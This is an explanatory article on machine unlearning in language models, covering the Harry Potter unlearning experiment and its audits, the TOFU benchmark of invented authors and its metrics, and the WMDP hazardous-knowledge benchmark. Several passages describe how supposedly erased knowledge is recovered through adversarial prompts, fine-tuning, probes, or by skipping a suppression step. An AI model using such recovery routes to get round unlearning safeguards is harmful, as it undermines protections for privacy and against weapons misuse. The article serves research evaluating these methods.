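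The formula fails when the reinforced model reverses the target model's ranking of two names from the books. Suppose the target model gives "Ron" a score of 5 and "Hermione" a score of 4, and the reinforced model, which predicts the scene more accurately, swaps the two scores. With $\alpha$ at 2, "Ron" stays at 5 and "Hermione" falls to 2, so Ron's share of their combined probability rises from 73% to 95%. The formula also does little when the target model already gives one word nearly all the probability, because further training hardly changes its prediction.

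### Replacing the names

To deal with these cases, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list the names and expressions specific to the books and suggest an ordinary substitute for each. This produced a dictionary of about 1,500 entries, in which Harry becomes Jon, Hogwarts becomes Mystic Academy and Quidditch becomes Skyball. A program applies the dictionary to the books and runs the translated text through the target model. The model may continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic", but it is unlikely to predict that word when the character is an unknown Jon.

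The program then uses these predictions as training labels for the original text. Given a sentence about Harry, the target model learns to continue it as if it were about Jon. Eldan and Russinovich describe this as forgetting the link between Harry Potter and magic. They considered giving the word "Harry" the internal representation of "Jon" but rejected the idea because the model would keep all the knowledge under another name.

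Translation can make the labels inconsistent with the original text. "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" becomes a sentence about Jon, so the label for the last word is "Jon". The model would learn that a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon, and early versions did write inconsistent text like this. Eldan and Russinovich therefore excluded repeated names within each block of text from the loss and lowered the scores of substitutes for names that had already appeared.

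The final method uses both techniques. The target model runs on the translated text and supplies the baseline scores in the formula, while the reinforced model runs on the original. This helps where the translation leaves clues to the original. Suppose a translated scene still suggests wizards, and the target model gives "wands" a score of 4 and "gaze" 2, while the reinforced model gives them 7 and 2. With $\alpha$ at 5, the value used in the paper, "wands" drops to 4 − 5 × (7 − 4) = −11 and "gaze" stays at 2. The token with the highest score becomes the label, here "gaze". The published labels include this substitution, in a sentence where the characters point their wands around a room.

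### What the unlearned model scored

The final fine-tuning took about half an hour on four A100 GPUs, or about two GPU-hours (the paper's abstract gives about one). This figure seems to exclude training the reinforced model and calling GPT-4, but it is still a tiny fraction of the compute used for the original training. The released model was fine-tuned for 120 steps, according to its Hugging Face model card.

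Eldan and Russinovich measured *familiarity* with the series in two ways. For the main score, they collected 300 prompts based on passages from the books, and GPT-4 graded the model's continuations. A continuation with a name or detail unique to the series counted five times as much as one with only typical themes, such as wizards, and anything weaker scored zero. Because GPT-4 graded inaccurately, they also inspected the final model's continuations by hand. The second score is the probability that the model gave to words specific to the books as the next word, averaged over 30 prompts.

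| | Before | 20 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, continuations | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.414 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.724 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.557 |
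| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.760 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.657 |
| Average of the seven benchmarks | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.605 |

The main score fell from the equivalent of 87 clear references to about two, if each clear reference adds one point and the total is divided by 300. Most of the drop came in the first 20 steps, while average benchmark accuracy barely changed. Accuracy then fell by about 1.4 percentage points over the remaining 100 steps.

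With the reinforced model alone and no dictionary, the method failed on prompts as basic as "Harry Potter's best friends are". The dictionary alone could reduce familiarity to the same level as the full method, but average benchmark accuracy then fell to 0.589, about twice the full method's loss.

The unlearned model's output gave Harry Potter's best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon" and described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. Eldan and Russinovich attribute these errors to Llama-2's general tendency to make up answers. But if a model were retrained without the novels, its training data would still include reviews and encyclopedia articles about them, and it could probably still identify Harry Potter, so by that standard the method removes too much. Eldan and Russinovich expected it to erase some related knowledge and suggested training the model on that material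 again.

Eldan and Russinovich also ran the experiment on Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters. It had trained only on synthetic text, so they trained it on the forget set before applying the unlearning method. They could have compared the unlearned model with the original Phi-1.5, which was a reasonable approximation of a model retrained without the forget set. The paper reports only that the results resembled those for Llama-2.

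Eldan and Russinovich reported other weaknesses. They found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools and a correct answer about the books' insult for people with non-magical parents. They considered these leaks encyclopedia-level knowledge that people could acquire without the novels. They warned that their tests could miss knowledge that a determined adversary would find, and released the model so that others could look for it. They also doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and often conveys ideas that can't be replaced using a dictionary. GPT-4's knowledge of the series may also have helped it build the dictionary, although early experiments suggested that it could find distinctive names in unfamiliar text. MUSE later tested a simplified version of the method on news and books.

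### A membership test

Within weeks, *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) examined the released model with a new form of membership inference called Min-K% Prob. The test averages the log probabilities of the least probable tokens in a text, by default the lowest 20%. The idea is that a text the model was not trained on usually contains a few words to which the model gives a low probability, even if most of the text is predictable. In a ten-token sentence whose two least probable tokens have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the score is −1.96. If those probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, the score is −5.76, which suggests that the model was not trained on the sentence.

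Shi and colleagues cut the first four novels into about 1,000 chunks of 512 words and scored each with both the original and the unlearned model. They flagged 188 chunks as possible failures because unlearning had changed their scores by less than about 15%. The same comparison using ordinary loss flagged none, presumably because an average over all the tokens can change a lot while the probabilities of the least likely tokens stay the same.

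An unchanged score can also mean that the original model never remembered the chunk, so Shi and colleagues checked what the unlearned model wrote. For 10 of the 188 chunks, GPT-4 rated the unlearned model's continuation at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the real story. They don't report how the original model did on the same chunks, so the result shows that some of the story remained but not how much was removed.

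They also flagged 103 of 1,000 questions about the series. On the flagged questions, the model's answers contained on average 23% of the words in the reference answer, compared with 10% on the others. Some correct answers are weak evidence that the model still knew the books, since anyone might guess that a dragon guards treasure, but others, such as the name of Hagrid's giant spider, are hard to guess. One answer correctly said that the spell "Alohomora" unlocks doors, but attributed it to a series called "Magic for Good". Similarly, in a transcript in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, the model defined "muggle" correctly but named Terry Pratchett as the author. In both cases, training had removed the fact's link to Harry Potter but not the fact itself.

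None of these tests measured how much of the novels the model could recite word for word, which a copyright owner would probably want to know first. This question has become more pressing with later models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3 and its successors had memorised about ten times more of some books than the paper's researchers had estimated as a worst case. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering four whole books almost verbatim from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including the first Harry Potter novel.

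### Eight further tests

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a broader set of tests on the released model. The model scored 0.09 on their version of the familiarity score, 77% below the original Llama-2. Eldan and Russinovich's figures show a 98% fall, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Lynch and colleagues used a different version of GPT-4 as the grader.

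Some of the forgetting persisted in Spanish and Russian, where the unlearned model's familiarity with the series also stayed below the original's. This is limited evidence, though, because Llama-2 is weak in both languages. Instructing the original model to act as if it knew nothing about the series also lowered its familiarity, but by less than unlearning did.

Adversarial prompts raised the unlearned model's score modestly. Further training on about a tenth of the series brought the score close to the original model's starting level, though the original model still scored higher after the same training. Some of the unlearned model's gain must be new learning from the excerpts. Separating that from recovered knowledge would require a comparison with a model never trained on the books.

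The trivia results are more damaging. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 1,239 questions about the series. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions, and only a little worse when given two answers to choose from. The researchers suggest that the familiarity score makes this method look more effective than it is, because a high score requires writing distinctive Harry Potter terms, which the method trains the model not to do. The model can choose between two trivia answers without writing any of those terms.

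They also trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's internal activations as it processes a question. Probes did equally well on the original and unlearned models when the wrong answer was easy to rule out, but somewhat worse on the unlearned model when the wrong answer was more plausible. Much of the information that distinguished right answers from wrong ones in the original model therefore remained in the unlearned model.

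Whether this counts as failure depends on the goal. A model retrained without the novels might answer many trivia questions from encyclopedia articles, so good trivia scores alone don't show that the books' influence remains. But the scores do contradict Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, last updated in August 2025, which still says that training erased almost all knowledge of the series, including what the model had learned from sources such as Wikipedia.

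Unlearning also reduced the model's familiarity with four of the five related subjects that Lynch and colleagues tested, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. The seven general benchmarks could not have detected this loss.

### One replacement name or twenty

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, traced some of these faults to the use of a single substitute for each name. They tried to make models forget real people, such as the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. To remove his birthplace, the original method takes the model's prediction for someone else, say Paul Marston, and trains the model to predict the same for Wattenbach. If the model predicts a definite birthplace for Marston, it learns to state confidently that Wattenbach was born there, which is false.

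Their version averages the predictions for 20 people. If the model gives each of them a different birthplace with a probability of 0.8, each place has a probability of only 0.04 in the average, so no answer stands out. The method also changes each substitute's name back to Wattenbach's in the predictions, so the model doesn't switch to another person halfway through a text. After this training, the model answered over 90% of questions about the forgotten people with a statement that the information was unavailable.

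Because the method replaces only the chosen person's name, the model can retain other facts from the same document. It can forget Wattenbach and still state that Rantzau, a place mentioned on his Wikipedia page, is in Holstein. This would suit the woman in the newspaper article, whose request covers only her own history. However, Liu and colleagues left celebrities out of their tests because facts about famous people appear in so many documents that removing them would damage the model, and the same problem arises with Harry Potter.

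They also tried the methods on TOFU's invented authors, using their own implementation of Eldan and Russinovich's method because the original code was not available. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, that implementation stayed below the 0.05 threshold, while both of their improved versions exceeded it. Averaging 20 substitutes made the model better at expressing uncertainty about what it had forgotten, but the version with a single substitute came closer to the retrained model, because a retrained model also makes specific guesses about people who weren't in its training data.

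## The TOFU benchmark of fictitious authors

Eldan and Russinovich had no model trained without the Harry Potter novels for comparison, because training one would have been too expensive. In January 2024, Maini and colleagues avoided this problem with TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark based on 200 invented authors. A researcher trains a model on facts about these authors, applies an unlearning method to make it forget some of them, and compares the result with a model that never learned about the ones to be forgotten.

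The TOFU researchers wanted to imitate the case of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article, much like the woman in the newspaper. They saw less point in making a model forget a president or a pop star, whom the public knows anyway.

### Two hundred invented authors

GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each author, or 4,000 in all. For example, one question is about the genre of Carmen Montenegro's books, and the answer is historical fiction.

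In their first attempt, Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 a general prompt, and the 50 authors it invented were much alike. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in 1975, and had birthdays in August. They had similar upbringings and a "magical" style, none of them wrote self-help, and their book titles often mentioned echoes, shadows, tides and whispers. A model could guess many of these facts without having read about the author, so a correct answer would be poor evidence that it had memorized anything.

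For the final dataset, the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations beforehand. They also supplied words from real book titles, taken from a public Goodreads dataset. The resulting biographies were much more varied. GPT-4 still generated names that fit the birthplace, so a model that has never come across an author can sometimes guess the country from the name. A model that has completely forgotten an author may therefore still answer some questions correctly.

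Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs for five passes, computing the loss only on the answers. Llama's ROUGE-L score on the answers rose from 0.36 to 0.98, and Phi's from 0.44 to 0.87. The scores before training were well above zero, presumably because the answers repeat words from the questions. The benchmark has three levels of difficulty:

| Split | Authors to forget | Pairs to forget | Pairs to retain |
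|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 40 | 3,960 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 3,800 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 | 3,600 |

### Cheap retraining and a limit on computation

Since the authors are fictitious, the 4,000 pairs are the model's only source of information about them. A researcher can therefore produce a model that never learned the forget set by fine-tuning the original Llama-2-7B again on the remaining pairs. TOFU calls this the *retain model*. Five passes in batches of 32 pairs take at most 625 updates, and Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics cards. If the forget set were about real people, producing a retain model would require finding every text that mentions them and repeating the original training without those texts.

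Because retraining takes so little compute, it would also be the obvious way to get the best score on the benchmark. TOFU rules it out by requiring that the computation for unlearning grow in proportion to the size of the forget set. Retraining takes almost the same time whether two authors are removed or twenty, so it breaks this rule. The rule recreates the situation of a company that has a huge body of training data and a removal request from one person.

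In the original experiments, each method made five passes through the forget set, or about six updates in total on the 1% split. Maini and colleagues concede that a limit on computation that grows linearly with the size of the forget set is perhaps not the best one, since they ultimately want a model the size of ChatGPT to forget a single person with very little computation.

### Scoring an answer

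TOFU has three ways to score what a model knows about a question. The *probability* score is

$$P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

where $P(a\mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $a$ after the question $q$, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent makes this an average per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36 = 0.6. Questions about real authors and general knowledge come with several possible answers, and for these the score is the right answer's share of the total probability.

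ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's generated answer matches the reference answer. TOFU uses only recall, so extra words don't lower the score.

The *truth ratio* compares wrong answers with a right one:

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}P(\hat a_j\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_j|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, and $\hat a_1$ to $\hat a_5$ are similarly worded wrong answers. For Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrase gives her primary literary genre as historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers gives "Romance" instead. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and the wrong answers. If the wrong answers have an average score of 0.12 and the paraphrase scores 0.60, the truth ratio is 0.12/0.60 = 0.2. If unlearning lowers the paraphrase's score to 0.15 and leaves the wrong answers at 0.12, the ratio rises to 0.8. At 1, the paraphrase and the wrong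 answers score equally on average, and above 1 the wrong answers score higher.

The formula uses a paraphrase because training inflates the probability of the exact wording. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) measured the size of this effect in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*. Llama-2-7B, trained on one wording of each TOFU fact, gave that wording an average probability score of 0.99 and an unseen paraphrase a score of 0.12. An unlearning method could therefore erase the memorised sentence but leave the model's preference for the right answer intact.

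The truth ratio can also detect some kinds of suppression. Suppose a developer trains the model to reply "I don't know", and the scores of all six answers fall by a factor of 100. ROUGE-L drops to almost zero, because the model no longer writes the answer. The truth ratio is still 0.0012/0.0060 = 0.2, because all six scores fell by the same factor.

### Model utility

After unlearning ten authors, a model should still correctly answer questions about the other 190 and retain everything it learned before training on any of them. TOFU tests this with three sets of questions, about invented authors in the retain set, real authors, and general facts, in order of increasing distance from the forget set. Zhang and colleagues note that the questions on retained authors come from 400 question-answer pairs that are in none of the forget sets.

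Each set gets all three scores, averaged over its questions. The truth ratio enters as $1-R$, or as zero if $R$ is above 1, so that higher is better. *Model utility* is the harmonic mean of the resulting nine numbers:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{9}{\sum_{k=1}^{9}1/s_k}$$

Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because one very low score reduces it sharply, even when the other scores are high. If eight of the scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the harmonic mean is 9/(8/0.8 + 1/0.05) = 9/30 = 0.30, while the ordinary mean is 0.72. Llama-2-7B has a utility of about 0.62 after training on all 200 authors, and a retrained model scores about the same. An unlearned model should therefore stay near 0.62 rather than approach 1.

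### Forget quality

On the forget set, the researchers compare the unlearned model with the retrained one. Each model has one truth ratio per question, so the 1% split gives two lists of 40 numbers. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's truth ratios that are no greater than $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the retrained model. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, or KS test, finds the value of $x$ at which these shares differ most:

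$$D=\max_x\,\lvert F_U(x)-F_R(x)\rvert$$

Suppose 30 of the unlearned model's 40 truth ratios are 0.7 or less, compared with 20 of the retrained model's 40. The gap at 0.7 is 10/40 = 0.25, and $D$ is 0.25 if the gap is no wider at any other value.

*Forget quality* is the test's p-value, the chance of a gap at least this wide if both lists came from the same distribution. When both lists contain $n$ numbers and the p-value is fairly small, the formula in the appendix of Maini and colleagues reduces to

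$$p\approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

Researchers usually count a method as successful if $p$ is above 0.05. Because $n$ is in the exponent, the number of questions largely decides how strict this is:

| Questions | Gap at which $p$ reaches 0.05 | $p$ for a gap of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.000007 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.00000000003 |

A method that leaves a gap of 0.25 passes on the 1% split and fails overwhelmingly on the 10% split, even though the unlearned model is equally far from the retrained one in both cases. (In practice, Zhang and colleagues scored at most 300 randomly chosen questions, following the original setup, so the last threshold is nearer 0.11.)

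The same effect appears before any unlearning. When Maini and colleagues compared the model trained on all 200 authors with the retrained ones, the p-value was 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the 1% split, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the 5% split and 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split. The formula gives gaps of about 0.45, 0.41 and 0.38 (using 300 questions for the 10% split). The gap narrowed slightly while the p-value fell by more than fifteen orders of magnitude. Scores from different splits therefore aren't comparable, and a low p-value on the 10% split isn't evidence that larger forget sets are harder to forget.

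A high p-value means that the test didn't detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. With 40 questions, the test will often miss a gap of 0.2. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) wrongly describes a method that passes as achieving "statistically significant forgetting", since a method passes when its difference from the retrained model is not significant.

The KS test also ignores which question produced which number. If the retrained model has a truth ratio of 0.2 on one question and 0.9 on another, and the unlearned model has these values swapped, the test treats the two lists as identical. An unlearned model could therefore retain one author's birthplace and be unusually wrong about another's without any effect on $p$. The standard test also assumes that the two lists are independent, but both models answer the same questions, and some questions are easier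 to guess than others. This dependence probably makes the test somewhat easier to pass.

Maini and colleagues checked the test on models whose training they knew. They compared models retrained for different splits, using authors that none of the models had been trained on, and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99, as expected. Llama-2-7B should also have passed before any training on TOFU, because it had not been trained on the fictitious authors either. It passed on the 1% split, with a p-value of 0.17, but failed on the other two, with 0.03 and 0.003. Maini and colleagues nevertheless count this check as a success. One likely reason for the low values is that the retrained model has learned the usual style of TOFU answers from its training on the other authors, and the original Llama hasn't. If so, forget quality reflects a model's familiarity with that style as well as its knowledge of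 the facts.

### What the first methods scored

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, gradient difference, the KL penalty and "I don't know" training. None of these methods raised forget quality above the 0.05 threshold on the 1% split. With Llama-2-7B, forget quality never rose above 0.01, which means the widest gap had shrunk from about 18 questions out of 40 to about 15. With Phi-1.5, it stayed below 0.001. Model utility hardly changed in these runs. Doubling the number of passes to ten with Phi-1.5 didn't bring any method over the threshold either.

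On the larger splits, some models reached high forget quality but were no longer usable. For instance, gradient ascent on 5% of the authors brought Llama-2-7B close to the retrained model on this measure, but its utility fell sharply. After only two passes, models often began to produce gibberish on all four sets of questions, including models that had trained with retain texts. When a Llama model unlearned with the KL penalty was asked what was next in the career of Raven Marais, an invented author, it started a sentence about a successful series of books and then repeated the word "running".

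Retain texts still helped, as gradient difference did better than gradient ascent alone. But with both gradient difference and "I don't know" training, utility first dropped steeply as forget quality rose, then recovered as forget quality declined. The two parts of the loss seem to have pulled the model back and forth, so the result depended heavily on when training stopped.

The damage was worst for knowledge closest to the forgotten authors. When Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of the fictitious authors with gradient difference, its ROUGE-L score fell steeply on both the forgotten and the retained authors. The score fell less on real authors and stayed about the same on general facts. Maini and colleagues call this *knowledge entanglement*. They note that machine learning methods are designed to generalise, but unlearning one author requires a change that doesn't, so it is unsurprising if a model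 that has unlearned some biographies also starts to get facts about Barack Obama wrong. The request from the woman in the newspaper would therefore be most likely to damage what the model knows about people with similar stories.

### Near-perfect scores within months

Other researchers soon reported much better results. Zhang and colleagues described three versions of NPO as nearly perfect on the 1% split, and some of the original baselines also passed in their experiments. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) called forgetting 1% of the authors "fairly straightforward". They fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. All the methods they compared came close to the retrained model on this split after a single pass.

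The original failures on the 1% split therefore seem to have had a lot to do with the settings. Six updates, the first of them deliberately small, may not have changed Llama-2-7B enough. Zhang and colleagues kept the same learning rate, which determines the size of each update, but made ten passes instead of five. Cha and colleagues made five passes with a learning rate ten times as high for Llama-2-7B. On the larger splits, gradient ascent and gradient difference quickly damaged the model in their experiments too.

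Two other papers compared new methods with the older ones on Llama-2-7B. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed ULD, and *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) proposed AltPO.

| Method | Tested by | Forget quality: 1% | 5% | 10% | Model utility: 1%, 5%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
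| Gradient ascent | Ji and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.52, 0.37, 0 |
| Gradient ascent | Mekala and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.004 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.53, 0.14, 0.35 |
| NPO with retain loss | Ji and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.57, 0.44, 0.53 |
| NPO with retain loss | Mekala and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.57, 0.63, 0.64 |
| ULD | Ji and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.62, 0.62, 0.62 |
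| AltPO | Mekala and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.62, 0.63, 0.62 |

The same method can score very differently from one paper to the next. Ji and colleagues got lower NPO scores on the 1% split than those originally reported, and they attribute the difference to random seeds. They also report each method's results from the pass where its forget quality was highest, which favours lucky fluctuations.

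Differences between scores above the threshold mean little, especially on the 1% split. With 40 questions, a widest gap of four questions gives a p-value of 0.99 and a gap of eight gives 0.40, so ULD's nearly perfect score and plain gradient ascent's score are only four questions apart. ULD's higher utility, 0.62 against 0.52 for gradient ascent, is stronger evidence that it was the better method.

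ULD reverses the usual task. Instead of training the target model to forget, Ji and colleagues train a small assistant model to remember the forget set and to be completely undecided about everything else. When the target model answers a question, a program subtracts the assistant's pre-softmax scores from the target's:

$$v_{\text{unlearned}}=v_{\text{target}}-\alpha\,v_{\text{assistant}}$$

Suppose the target model gives "Historical" a score of 6 and "Romance" a score of 3 as Carmen Montenegro's genre, the assistant gives them 5 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. Subtracting $\alpha$ times the assistant's scores leaves both words at 2.25, so "Historical", the right answer, no longer scores higher. For a retained author, the assistant ideally gives every word the same score, so the subtraction doesn't change their probabilities. Neither part of the assistant's training uses an unbounded loss,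 which is why the method is so stable. The assistant consists of the first 8 of Llama's 32 layers, with about 20 million trainable parameters.

However, this only suppresses the information. The target model's weights are unchanged, so anyone who has them can skip the subtraction. This doesn't show up in TOFU's scores, because they depend only on the final output probabilities.

ULD's forget quality also depends on training data that resembles the test. Ji and colleagues trained the assistant on paraphrases of the forgotten answers, and trained it to be undecided about wrong versions of them. The truth ratio compares these same two kinds of text. Without the extra data, forget quality on the 10% split was 10⁻⁷, and adding the paraphrases alone raised it to 0.51. Giving the same data to the older methods made them worse, so the data alone can't account for the result. But the resemblance suggests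 that ULD might do less well on a test with a different form.

### Nonsense about the forgotten authors

In AltPO, the model generates several plausible alternatives to each answer it should forget, such as a different genre for Carmen Montenegro, and is then trained with DPO to prefer these to the original. Mekala and colleagues developed the method because models unlearned with NPO or refusal training often replied to questions about forgotten authors with nonsense, or changed the author's name halfway through.

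Maini and colleagues foresaw part of this problem, warning that a model producing gibberish might assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers and so pass the forget quality test. They expected the model's low utility to reveal the problem. Their own checks suggest that such a model is less likely to pass than they feared. A model with random weights failed on all three splits, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the largest. Its truth ratios were presumably all close to 1, whereas a retrained model's are more spread out.

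A model can score well on both forget quality and model utility and still write nonsense about the forgotten authors. Forget quality is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to sentences that GPT-4 wrote in advance, so it doesn't measure what the model would write itself. Model utility does include the model's own writing, but only on questions about other subjects.

To measure this, Mekala and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether answers to questions about forgotten authors were sensible and consistent with the question, but not whether they were correct. On the 10% split, the retrained model scored 1.0, AltPO 0.86 and NPO 0.20, although NPO's forget quality was 0.68 and its utility was slightly higher than the retrained model's. Answers that fail this test are a problem for privacy as well as quality, because if a model writes normally about everyone except one woman,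 a curious user can tell that somebody asked for her removal.

Cha and colleagues replace gradient ascent with a loss that has a lower bound and favours the most probable alternative to each forgotten word. Their method preserved utility much better, but in some runs on the 10% split, forget quality peaked and then fell as training continued. They compare this with the Streisand effect that Golatkar and colleagues described, in which too much unlearning makes the forgotten data stand out.

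*UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes TOFU as one of the most common unlearning benchmarks for language models, and the OpenUnlearning software framework has extended it to many newer models. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses forget quality for deletion requests that arrive one after another. It computes the score over all the requests together, so a method loses points if the model again recalls authors removed earlier. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moved forget quality to an appendix because it found the measure so sensitive and so often close to zero. Later audits have examined TOFU's scores more closely.

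### What the benchmark leaves out

TOFU supplies both the forget set and the retain set. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding these sets is a major part of the problem in practice, and that their benchmark covers only unlearning and measuring the result.

TOFU also tests only facts that a model learned in fine-tuning, because this limits the compute needed to train the reference model. It is unclear whether the results carry over to facts from the original training. In TOFU, the model is trained on the invented authors briefly, at the very end of its training, so no later updates build on those facts, whereas later updates would build on the newspaper article. The dataset has also been public since January 2024, so a base model trained on more recent web pages could already have learned about the invented authors. Leaving them out of the fine-tuning would then no longer produce a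 true retrained model.

A single retrained model is also a limited standard, because a proper test of the (ε, δ) condition would involve training many models. The rules of a 2023 NeurIPS competition on unlearning called for more than 500 copies, which was infeasible for models the size of Llama-2-7B. Maini and colleagues therefore compare two models by their truth ratios and accept that a passing score doesn't establish (ε, δ) unlearning.

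The results also depend on how the training texts present the facts. Wu and colleagues found that unlearning works better if the model learned each fact in several wordings, whereas TOFU uses only one. It works worse if facts to forget and facts to keep occur in the same passage. This doesn't happen in TOFU, because the model has to forget either everything about an author or nothing. Maini and colleagues left removing individual facts about a person for later work, on the grounds that nobody yet knew how to remove a whole person. Many real requests would be to remove only some facts. The woman might want a model to forget her bankruptcy but still tell customers where her shop is.

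## The WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge

TOFU's forget set is a list of invented authors, and a researcher can produce a retrained model with a few hundred training updates. A developer who wants to make a model useless to someone building a biological weapon has no complete forget set and no retrained model, because the relevant knowledge is spread across thousands of papers, textbooks and forum posts.

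*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) evaluates unlearning with four-choice questions instead of a comparison with a retrained model. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An unlearning method succeeds if the model's score on these questions falls to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, while its scores on general tests barely change.

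The unlearning method never trains on the WMDP questions. It trains on a sample of text about a hazardous subject and has to generalise from that sample to the whole subject. In TOFU, generalisation was the problem, since forgetting some authors damaged what the model knew about the others. In WMDP, some generalisation is necessary, and the difficulty is keeping it from spreading beyond the hazardous subject.

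### Two editions

The benchmark has two editions. The first came out in March 2024 with an unlearning method called CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning). Li and colleagues presented the second that July at ICML, a machine learning conference. They used a smaller set of questions and replaced CUT with a method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning).

| | March 2024 | ICML 2024 |
|---|---|---|
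| Biology questions | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Cybersecurity questions | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry questions | 412 | 408 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |
| Unlearning method | CUT | RMU |

The date on a copy doesn't reliably show which edition it is. Version 7 of the preprint matches the ICML paper, but the text now at the preprint's main address cites a White House plan from July 2025 and still has 4,157 questions and CUT. Below, "the CUT edition" means the text with 4,157 questions and "the RMU edition" means the one with 3,668. Scores from the two editions aren't strictly comparable, because the RMU edition omits 489 of the CUT edition's questions, nearly all in biology and cybersecurity.

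### Questions close to the dangerous ones

A public test of how to make weapons would help people make them, so Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The bottom level is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do or what ransomware is, which a model should keep. The top level is information that someone could use directly in an attack, which the benchmark leaves out. WMDP tests the middle level, on the assumption that a model that has lost this knowledge will have lost the top level too.

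The questions are *proxies* for hazardous knowledge, and they are of three kinds. Some cover a precursor, which is something a person would have to understand before taking a dangerous step. Others cover a neighbour of the dangerous knowledge. In chemistry, for example, a single topic can contain both harmless and very sensitive questions, and the writers chose ones near the boundary. The rest cover a component. Knowing how one part of a cyberweapon works isn't enough to build the weapon, but a model that knows none of the parts can't be much help. Where a component also has defensive uses, the writers preferred knowledge that is mainly useful to attackers.

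Specialists chose which subjects to cover by first writing *threat models*, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. The biology threat model covers the initial idea, design, construction and testing, and concentrates on diseases that spread from person to person. The cybersecurity threat model has four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control after a break-in. About 65% of the cybersecurity questions in the CUT edition belong to the second stage, finding weaknesses and writing code that exploits them. This stage is often the hardest part of an attack, and once someone has packaged the result, much less skilled people can use it.

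At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Experts also flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped those immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists judged each question in those subjects. Lawyers helped the team check the dataset against US export controls. The whole process cost over $200,000, or roughly $50 a question.

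### Why a low score says more than a high one

Building a weapon takes many facts and the ability to put them together in the right order, but WMDP tests only for the facts. A model that fails probably can't supply them, so it is unlikely to be of much use to an attacker. It may still be unable to plan anything even if it passes. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the biology questions in the CUT edition. Li and colleagues don't take such a high score as proof of danger, but suggest treating it as a reason for closer testing, for instance by having biosecurity experts try to get harmful help out of the model.

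A high WMDP score may overstate what a model understands. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the training data, so a model can answer some of them from memory. A four-option multiple-choice question also doesn't test whether the model would explain the matter clearly to someone halfway through a project.

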